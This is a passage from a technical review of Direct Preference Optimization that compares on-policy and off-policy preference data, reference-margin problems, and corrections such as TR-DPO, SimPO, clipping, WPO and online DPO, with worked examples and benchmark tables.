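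The smaller preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did, but ranking accuracy didn't predict which policies wrote better responses. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the original pairs correctly, while the on-policy models ranked about 50 per cent or less correctly but wrote better responses. None of the policies ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

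The researchers also replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. A gap between on-policy and offline training remained on most datasets, but shuffling the on-policy pairs now hurt performance very little. This suggests that order matters mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of a response, perhaps because doing this to text the model no longer writes has unpredictable side effects. The gap between on-policy and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

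Taking at least one response in each pair from the reference policy helped most. Pairs of a reference response and an early on-policy response worked much better than pairs of an early and a late on-policy response. The original data, in which both responses resemble the reference policy's, were also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues conclude that data near the reference policy can at least produce one solid step of improvement, like the first stage of on-policy training.

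### One distant response or two

In a small simulation, Yan and colleagues made the chosen response, the rejected one, both or neither distant from the reference policy. They tested the same four combinations on Baichuan2-13B, a 2023 model, and a 33-billion-parameter version of it. For the near responses, they sampled eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst. The distant chosen responses were the solutions supplied with MATH, and the distant rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

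The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. No model was trained on SuperCLUE-Math, the second test. The paper's combined scores weight the two tests differently for the two models, so the table lists the results for each test separately.

| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
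| Near | Near | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Distant | Near | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Near | Distant | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Distant | Distant | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixing in any off-policy data makes DPO worse. The 13B results mostly fit this conclusion, but the "near" responses for this model came from the 33B model, because the 13B model couldn't write enough good solutions. They justify this by noting that the two models share training data. Still, the 13B model learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the best row in its columns partly reflects better data.

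The 33B results don't support the conclusion. All four datasets improved the 33B model's MATH score, and the differences between them are not much larger than sampling error. On SuperCLUE-Math, pairs with two distant responses did exactly as well as pairs with two near ones. The score fell only when the two responses came from different sources. The model trained with distant rejected responses gave as many correct final answers as before but lost marks for its written reasoning. Distant chosen responses did more harm, reducing correct final answers from 84.4 to 79.0 per cent.

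Pairing a supplied solution with the model's own mistake is a common way to build mathematics data, but it produces very negative reference margins. The 33B reference policy gave the supplied solutions an average log-probability of −1.43 nats per token and its own rejected solutions −0.35. If both had 200 tokens, the reference margin would be about −216 nats. After training, the averages were −1.27 and −0.43, which would give a policy margin of about −170 nats. The relative margin would then be about 46 nats, and the loss only 0.01 at the beta of 0.1 used in training. DPO would have almost stopped learning from such a pair while the model still strongly favoured its own mistake.

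### When better responses outweigh distance

A model's ability limits the quality of its own responses, so better responses from another model might make up for being further from the reference policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, first compared the two sources on a version of Mistral 7B that had been through light supervised fine-tuning. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five responses from this model and five from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A reward model picked the best and worst of each five, which gave one on-policy and one off-policy dataset. Training on the off-policy pairs produced a clearly better model than training on the on-policy pairs.

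The advantage disappeared with models that had already been extensively instruction-tuned. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Trained model | Before DPO | Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B | The model's own pairs | Qwen opening, own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
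| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | not given | 50.7% | 50.4% | 56.1% |

In the first two rows, off-policy pairs still produced most of the improvement. For Llama, they added 24.3 points, compared with 25.5 for its own pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of outside model mattered more. Gemma-2-9B's win rate was 65.9 per cent when it trained on pairs from Llama 3.3 70B, but only 57.2 per cent with pairs from Athene-70B, another large chat model.

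Wang and colleagues think off-policy pairs worked better than on-policy pairs for Mistral because a shift in distribution hurts a lightly tuned model less. Mistral was also much weaker than Qwen, so it had more to gain from better responses. The two kinds of pairs worked equally well for Gemma-2-2B, a small model with extensive tuning, which suggests that this second explanation matters too. Nobody has separated the two explanations by training lightly and heavily tuned versions of the same model on pairs of equal quality.

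The last column of the table shows their compromise, in which Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the model being trained writes the rest. In one example, the model refused when prompted for a specific event, but described one when given the opening "A few years ago". A few tokens from Qwen raised the average reward noticeably, while the rest of the response remained typical of the model. Longer openings increased the reward only a little more and made the responses less typical. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best learning rate but used previously recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

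*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the effect of response quality more directly. It started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, replacing the second-worst response with the best as the chosen one raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent for models trained on UltraFeedback. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

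Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the chosen responses fixed and substituted worse rejected ones, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Much of this gain may be imitation. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model. If beta times the relative margin is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average DPO gradient is approximately

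$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second expectation is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so raising all of the model's samples in proportion to their probability changes nothing. The remaining term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The experiment matched this prediction. On UltraFeedback, further supervised fine-tuning raised the win rate from 12.7 to 35.8 per cent, and DPO with fresh rejected responses raised it to 37.6 per cent.

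Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, so imitation isn't always this effective. Their chosen responses weren't necessarily the best of five, which may explain part of the difference in results.

On-policy data helped here as well, but mainly when the chosen responses were good. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs that had on-policy rejected responses raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent with poor ones. Doubling the on-policy share gave no further improvement.

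### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

DPO can sometimes improve a model even when the chosen responses are worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The trained models matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3 had relied on supervision from much stronger models such as GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning on such weak responses can make a model worse, so the improvement must come from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, not from imitating the chosen ones.

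*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a formula for DPO's optimum that shows how this could work. The formula reweights the reference policy by the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter model checks its arithmetic in 40 per cent of its answers, the smaller one in 20 per cent, and the model being trained in 50 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of checking are multiplied by $(0.4/0.2)/(0.6/0.8) \approx 2.67$, and the trained model's rate rises to 73 per cent. Imitating the chosen responses would have lowered it towards 40 per cent. If both small models show some odd habit equally often, its ratio is 1 and DPO does not change how often the trained model shows it.

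Ettinger and colleagues used this approach for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, pairing responses from a strong and a weak Qwen3 model. The pairs are fully off-policy because both responses come from the Qwen3 family rather than from Olmo.

Cai and colleagues tested how the source of the rejected responses affects DPO, using 2024's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then ran DPO on new problems, keeping GPT-4o's solutions as the chosen responses and varying only the source of the incorrect programs used as rejected responses. Incorrect programs from smaller models gave better results than the model's own in all 18 combinations of model and source, even though the model's own mistakes are the ones it needs to stop making. This was true whether those mistakes came from before or after the fine-tuning,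 and smaller models' mistakes also gave better results in mathematics.

A further test gradually replaced the 14B model's own mistakes with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate on held-out problems rose from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent as the Llama share went from zero to 100 per cent.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's mistakes are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a near miss might work except when every number is negative. It shares most of its approach with the correct program, so lowering its probability works against much of what the model learns from the chosen response. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on the main requirement. This explanation is similar to the one that attributes likelihood displacement to similar representations of the chosen and rejected responses.

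Rejected programs help DPO even when they answer the wrong question. When the researchers attached them to the wrong prompts, or also shuffled their tokens, DPO still did better than with gibberish of the same length. With gibberish, DPO did little better than further training on the chosen responses alone. Part of the benefit therefore comes from what the rejected text has in common with code in general, not from the error in each program.

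### Conditions that reconcile the results

The experiments disagree less if we consider a pair's distance from the reference policy separately from what the model learns from that pair. With DPO, the model learns whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, so pairs from distant sources should work when that difference is mostly quality. This is roughly the case in delta learning, where both responses come from one model family and share its style. It would also explain why Yan and colleagues' 33B model did well when both responses were distant and badly when only one was, since the model also learns the difference in writing style from a mixed pair. The Llama programs in Cai and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation less well, because they came from a different family than both the trained model and GPT-4o. But tests had verified that every chosen program was right and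 every rejected one wrong, so quality may still have been the main difference.

The choice of reference policy also matters. Cai and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's solutions, so the chosen response in each pair was near the reference policy even when the rejected one was not. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that one response should come from near the reference policy. The worst result came from running DPO on the pretrained Code Llama, which had not been fine-tuned this way.

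The better a model already is, the less it can gain from another model's responses. A much stronger model's responses offered a lot to the lightly tuned Mistral but less to Gemma-2-9B, whose own responses already had nearly the same average reward as Qwen's (0.147 against 0.151). When the other model's responses are hardly better, even a small disadvantage from their distance to the reference policy can outweigh the gain in quality.

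Training length probably explains another part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues made a single pass over the data, while some of Tang and colleagues' offline runs lasted 20,000 steps and moved far from the reference policy. A fixed dataset has more time to become out of date in a long run, particularly when high rewards are far from where the model starts.

The test also affects which source looks better. Responses written in the style of strong chat models score higher on AlpacaEval, and a model can learn that style directly from off-policy chosen responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training on the best UltraFeedback pairs nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 76.8 to 80.4 per cent. Style affects scores much less on Xu and colleagues' programming test and Yan and colleagues' mathematics tests.

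None of these comparisons changes distance while holding both quality and contrast fixed. Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data comes closest for mismatch that grows during training, because the pairs stay the same. Cai and colleagues' comparison of likely and unlikely incorrect programs from the same source comes closest for initial distance. The unlikely programs worked slightly better, but the comparison covers only the rejected response, and two programs that fail their tests can still be wrong to different degrees.

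## Corrections that need no new preference labels

Several corrections to DPO need no new preference labels. Some address negative reference margins by changing the reference policy or how the loss uses it. Others address pairs of responses that the model is very unlikely to write, responses that appear in no pair, or implicit rewards that grow without limit.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses

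Before DPO, developers can fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended, by minimizing

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

and use the result as both the reference policy and the starting point. The DPO loss stays the same. The chosen responses become more typical of the reference policy, which helped DPO in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

Fine-tuning has less effect on the reference margin. If the two responses are similar, it raises the log-probability of both, and the margin improves only by the difference between the gains. For example, if the chosen response gains 12 nats and the rejected one gains 10, a reference margin of −3 becomes −1, so the reference policy still favours the rejected response. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses can also make it worse if they are weaker than its own, as in the delta learning experiments.

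Developers can also add the fine-tuning term to the DPO loss with a small weight. Yuan and colleagues tried five weights with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The best weight raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 26.1 per cent, but it raised ranking accuracy only from 55.9 to 56.3 per cent. The term may keep the chosen response from losing probability, but it hardly corrects wrong rankings.

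### Letting the reference policy follow the model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference policy during training. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), has two versions. The hard version copies the current model into the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. The soft version mixes the two sets of parameters after every step:

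$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

A hard update resets every relative margin to zero and every gradient weight to one half, so a pair that DPO had almost stopped correcting gets the same weight as it did at the start.

In theory, periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy, as TR-DPO does, is the same as lowering beta. If training reached the exact optimum between updates, each phase would multiply the model's probabilities by the same function of the reward. After $k$ phases, the policy would match the optimum of one DPO run with beta divided by $k$. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering beta in ordinary DPO didn't give the same results. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia 2.8B models trained with the two methods had similar quality scores while they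 stayed close to the starting model. As the models moved further from it, DPO's scores fell earlier, and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* suggests that resetting the reference policy helps because the DPO loss flattens as relative margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the chosen response's probability. In the small task with three actions per step, DPO had moved probability to sequences outside the data, whereas both versions of TR-DPO lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the chosen ones.

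The results with larger models are good but uneven. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2 per cent with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones, but Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another paper. Yuan and colleagues compared the methods again and found a gain of 7.5 points for Llama-3-8B but only 2.3 for Mistral 7B. In direct comparisons on dialogue and summarization with three sizes of Pythia, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve cases.

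With soft updates, the reference policy barely constrains the model. At a typical setting of $\eta = 0.6$, it lags less than one step behind the model on average. Relative margins therefore stay close to zero, every pair keeps a weight of about one half, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the model moves. Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate when they removed the weight, so the good results may depend on short training runs.

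### Using a trained model as the reference policy

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, change the reference policy before training instead. They first train the starting model on the preference pairs, using DPO or another method, and take the result as the new reference policy, which they call the guiding reference. They then run DPO on the original starting model with the same pairs and this new reference.

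The model and the reference policy now differ from the first step, and so do the weights of the pairs. If the first run raised a pair's policy margin by $g$ nats, the pair's starting weight in the second run is

$$\sigma(\beta g)$$

Pairs that the model learned well in the first run start with a weight above one half, and pairs that it got worse on start below. Pan and colleagues see this as an advantage because training concentrates on pairs that suit the model.

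For badly misranked pairs, though, using a DPO checkpoint as the guiding reference makes underfitting worse. The VPN pair, for example, still had a gradient weight of about 0.95 at the best checkpoint of Chen and colleagues' DPO run. If that checkpoint became the guiding reference and beta stayed the same, the pair's weight would be about 0.05 at the start of the second run.

Pre-DPO nonetheless raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points across four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families and two methods for the first training run. A second pass of ordinary DPO, which takes as much compute, did worse in both cases that Pan and colleagues tested. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, it reached 35.2 per cent, compared with 39.3 for Pre-DPO. Pre-DPO's average gain was about 3 points when the pairs came from other models and 2 points when they came from the model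 being trained. Most of the benefit therefore seems unrelated to distance from the reference policy.

### Removing the reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, leave the reference policy out of the loss. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{s}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{s}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

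Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Meng and colleagues write the constant $s$ as $\beta$, but it only sets a scale, since the loss has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They recommend 2 to 2.5 for $s$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$.

Without a reference margin, the loss can be small only when the model ranks the pair correctly by average log-probability. Averaging also removes much of the effect of length, which caused most of the 458-nat error on the VPN pair.

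For Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO reached a win rate of 21.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 for DPO. Removing the reference policy can't be the whole explanation, because CPO also removes it and reached only 9.8 per cent in tests by Meng and colleagues. Unlike SimPO, CPO keeps total log-probabilities and adds a fine-tuning term.

Length normalization may matter more. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, SimPO clearly beat DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs, while DPO did slightly better on pairs sampled from the model itself. They point out that the two responses in the original pairs differ more in length. Those pairs are also further from the reference policy, so the comparison can't show whether length or distance explains SimPO's advantage. The results from Meng and colleagues are less clear evidence for distance. SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points when Mistral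 was trained on pairs from other models, and by 5.3 points when an instruction-tuned Mistral was trained on its own responses.

### Clipping the reference margin

Clipped-reference DPO keeps the reference policy for pairs that it ranks correctly and ignores it for the rest:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues call this method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. HyPO is also the name of a different method, which adds to DPO a KL penalty on the model's own samples.

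Clipping prevents premature satisfaction on pairs that the reference policy misranks. It also changes the optimum. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the best policy margin becomes

$$\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

which is positive whenever a majority prefers it.

Yuan and colleagues argue that choosing a better reference policy isn't enough by itself. Their reference policy had already been trained with SimPO, but it still had negative margins on about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs. They computed these margins from total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on per-token averages, so some of the negative margins probably reflect response length.

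In a test that changed only the clipping, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 28.8 per cent, and the clipped version won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO. Training took about the same time. The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, also relies on a reference policy already trained with SimPO and an extra margin of 10 nats. The full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four win rates for two Llama models, and clipping alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

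Clipping breaks the link between DPO and a single KL-penalized objective. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C log-probabilities of −10, −13 and −16, and people prefer B to A and A to C. Clipping treats A and B as equally likely under the reference policy, but keeps the margins of 3 nats for B over C and 6 nats for A over C. No reference policy can have all three margins, so comparisons that share responses can train the model towards inconsistent targets.

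### One pair under each correction

In the earlier worked example, the reference margin was −3, beta was 1, and training had raised the policy margin to −1. The table shows how strongly each method would still correct the pair at that point, and where its exact optimum lies if 80 per cent of raters prefer the chosen response.

| Method | Reference margin in the loss | Gradient weight at a policy margin of −1 | Policy margin at the optimum |
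|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −3 | 0.12 | −1.61 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on chosen responses | −1 | 0.50 | +0.39 |
| TR-DPO after one hard update | −1 | 0.50 | +0.39 |
| Pre-DPO | −1 | 0.50 | +0.39 |
| Clipped-reference DPO | 0 | 0.73 | +1.39 |
| SimPO | none | 0.74 | +47.7 |

The second row assumes that fine-tuning improves the reference margin by 2 nats. The TR-DPO row assumes that the reference is updated when the policy margin is −1, and the Pre-DPO row assumes that the first run stopped at that margin. The last row assumes two 50-token responses, with $s = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$.

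Three of the methods reach the same loss on this pair in different ways. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen response before DPO begins. TR-DPO continues from the partly trained model, and each further reference update would raise the optimum by another 1.39 nats. Pre-DPO returns the policy to a margin of −3, where the pair's weight is 0.88, and trains towards the same optimum. None of them guarantees a correct ranking, because the optimum would still be negative if the new reference margin were −2 instead of −1.

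SimPO's optimum is so much higher mainly because of its scale. For 50-token responses, dividing $s$ by the length gives 0.05, which has the same effect in the loss as a beta of 0.05. If DPO used that beta, its optimal relative margin would also be large, at about 28 nats. Both responses have the same length in this example, so SimPO's length correction has no effect.

### Reweighting pairs to imitate on-policy data

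Correcting the reference margin doesn't make the pairs resemble the model's own writing. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving more weight to pairs the current model is likely to write.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the product of the probabilities the current model assigns to its two responses, treating that product as a constant when computing the gradient. This has the same effect as a hypothetical procedure in which the current model samples two responses to a prompt and developers keep the pair only if it is already in the labelled dataset. Over many samples, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to that product.

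Exact probabilities would be useless as weights because almost all of them are practically zero. WPO therefore uses an average over tokens, with a correction for how certain the model is at each position:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the expected probability of a token sampled at that position, so responses typical of the model get a weight near 1.

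With pairs from other models, replacing DPO with WPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. The two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn conversations.

WPO only loosely approximates on-policy sampling. In the mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues, WPO without its correction for certainty would give a supplied solution about a third of the weight of the 33-billion-parameter model's own rejected solution. If both solutions were 200 tokens long, their actual probabilities would differ by a factor of $e^{216}$.

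*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises a different objection. A proper correction divides a response's probability under the current model by its probability under the policy that generated it. WPO omits the denominator, which is correct only if that policy was equally likely to generate every response. The paper still found that WPO consistently improved on DPO, so its benefit may come mostly from ignoring pairs that the current model is unlikely to generate.

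WPO's weighting also limits what it can learn. Cai and colleagues got slightly better results from unlikely rejected programs than from likely ones, but WPO would give the unlikely ones less weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative margin, so a negative reference margin distorts the remaining pairs as it does in DPO.

### A KL penalty on the model's own samples

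Reweighting can't add a response that is missing from the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* addresses missing coverage by adding the KL penalty that PPO uses to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the current model generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The method computes each response's log-ratio between the model and the reference policy, then lowers the probability of responses with above-average log-ratios. It needs no labels or reward model for these responses.

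In the earlier example with three responses, a policy that always writes $y_1$ and one that writes $y_3$ nine times out of ten had the same DPO loss. If the reference policy gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence from it would be 0.69 nats for the first policy and 12.2 nats for the second, so the penalty would be much smaller for the policy that always writes $y_1$.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent, and its KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats. KL divergence remained lower with the penalty when both methods trained for five passes over the data. PPO had higher win rates in comparable experiments, but it also needs a reward model and a value network.

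The penalty doesn't distinguish good uncovered responses from bad ones, so it also limits useful extrapolation. It can't correct a misranked pair, because pulling the model towards the reference policy tends to preserve a negative reference margin, the opposite of what clipping does. Generating text at every step also loses part of DPO's speed advantage.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model but avoid reinforcement learning. They train the reward model on the preference pairs, compute its scores once, and then train the policy so that its implicit rewards match them:

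$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\Big)^2$$

Both margins in this loss compare $y_1$ with $y_2$, regardless of which response people prefer. IPO is the special case where every pair has the same reward gap.

Distillation mainly corrects the overfitting caused by having one label per pair. The reward model's scores are finite, so the relative margin has a finite target. Fisch and colleagues prove that matching the true reward on data that include every possible response gives the optimal policy for the original objective. The method can also use unlabelled responses, which could improve coverage, but their experiments reused the responses in the preference pairs.

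Distillation still includes the reference margin. If the reward model's gap for a pair is correct, distillation has the same optimum as DPO, so the pair in the table would again end at a policy margin of −1.61.

A further version trains several reward models, matches whichever is closest to the policy's current implicit reward, and adds a penalty for lowering the probability of responses that the reference policy writes. To test it, Fisch and colleagues chose 30,000 summary pairs so that the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They evaluated the results with a separate scorer that generally gave longer summaries higher scores. When the training labels favoured shorter summaries, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the one with several reward models usually did best. These reward models came from subsets of the data with different length biases, so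 some lacked the bias in the policy's training pairs.

On dialogue data without an added bias, distillation improved only slightly over DPO. With several reward models, it beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for DPO. The strongest evidence for distillation therefore concerns misleading labels, not distance from the reference policy.

### Distributionally robust DPO

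Some methods described as handling "distribution shift" address a different problem. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well in the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies it to DPO to handle shifts in the mix of groups in the data, in the prompts, and in how people label a given pair. *TPO* keeps the response pairs fixed, so it doesn't correct for responses far from the reference policy.

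TPO's treatment of labels does reduce overfitting. If up to a share $\rho$ of labels might be wrong, the worst-case loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(z) + \rho \max(0, z), \qquad z = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, this loss is minimized at $z = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the target is 1.39, the same as DPO's target when 80 per cent of raters agree with the label. At a beta of 1, a pair with a reference margin of −3 therefore stays misranked, because reaching the target raises its margin only to −1.61.

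Jian and Yang tested TPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When all three shifts occurred together, TPO reached a preference accuracy of 85.3 per cent and DPO reached 82.6 per cent. Among the earlier methods they review, Dr.DPO and rDPO target errors in the preference data, while WDPO and KLDPO guard against changes in the preference distribution as a whole. None of these methods specifically corrects the distance between the responses and the reference policy.

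### What a weaker anchor costs

A method that corrects distant pairs has to let the model move far from the reference policy. For a pair with a reference margin of −200 nats, a beta of 0.1 and 80 per cent agreement, DPO's exact optimum moves the margin by 13.9 nats and leaves the ranking wrong. TR-DPO would need 15 full phases to correct the ranking, while clipping moves the margin by 214 nats in one run. In a network with shared parameters, changes of that size can affect many other responses, including ones the model already wrote well.

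Experiments have produced less evidence of lost abilities than this argument suggests. Pan and colleagues warn that SimPO increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training erases earlier skills, but they tested it on only two chat benchmarks. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed low. They attribute this to a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the model's resistance to forgetting, none of which SimPO's loss guarantees. Yuan and colleagues found that clipping did no additional harm on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues got better responses at a greater distance from the starting model, although GPT-4 judged them on only 150 prompts.

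In *The Importance of Online Data*, adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO, which keeps the model closer to the reference policy, prevented nearly all of the drop in MT-Bench score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after DPO with the penalty. Its average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, at 65.1, 65.3 and 65.5 per cent respectively.

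The risk of removing the anchor probably depends on the data and the length of training. A single pass over varied pairs with a small learning rate limits how far any of these methods can move the model, so the risk is greater in a long run on a narrow dataset. A stronger anchor is also preferable when labels are noisy, since SimPO can amplify the noise just as clipping can.

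## Iterative and online DPO

Iterative and online DPO sample new pairs of responses from the model during training and get preference labels for them. These labels show whether people would like the responses the model writes at that stage, which a fixed dataset can't show.

### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
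2. Ask a labeller which response is better. With more than two responses, a common choice is to keep the best and the worst.
3. Update the model on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Start again with the updated model.

In iterative DPO, each round covers a large set of prompts, and training may take only three to five rounds. In online DPO, each round is a single training step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the schedules in between semi-online. In these schedules, the model changes at every step, but the responses are generated by a separate copy that is updated only every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

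The sampled responses depend on the model's parameters, so the full gradient of the average loss would include a term for the sampling. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves this term out and treats each sampled response as fixed text. The term would make pairs with a high loss less likely, so the model could reduce its loss by avoiding the comparisons it gets wrong instead of learning from them.

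"Online" describes only where the responses come from. Developers also have to choose a labeller and decide whether to keep the original reference policy or replace it with a recent copy of the model. Experiments differ on all of these points.

| Experiment | New samples | Labeller | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Every step | A large language model | Fixed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Every 1, 10 or 100 steps | A program that checks the final answer | Replaced along with the sampling copy |
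| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Every 1, 5 or 10 steps | A reward model | Fixed |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Four rounds | A reward model | Replaced each round |
| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* | Three or five rounds | A reward model | Fixed |

### The labeller is a separate scorer

Offline DPO needs no scorer once the dataset is complete. Online DPO brings back the explicit scorer that DPO was designed to avoid, because the new responses the model generates have to be judged. It still doesn't need PPO's value network.

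The information objection applies when the labeller is a reward model trained on the original pairs. People, answer checkers and AI judges trained on other data can all add information, but people are usually too slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues saw a change in the model's behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, which took roughly 256,000 samples.

Guo and colleagues instead used a language model as the labeller, to pick the better of two responses to each prompt. Because language models can favour whichever response comes first, the method scores each pair in both orders and averages the results. Developers can change which responses the labeller prefers by editing its instructions. When they asked for answers that were "helpful and very short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. The human quality rating also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, only just above the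 starting model's 3.19.

Online training keeps the policy's data up to date, but the data used to train a frozen reward model can still become outdated. Tang and colleagues found that, on pairs from an on-policy run, their preference model agreed less often with the larger model that stood in for human judgement as training moved the policy away from the responses in the original dataset. Even with fresh samples, win rates eventually fell as KL divergence grew.

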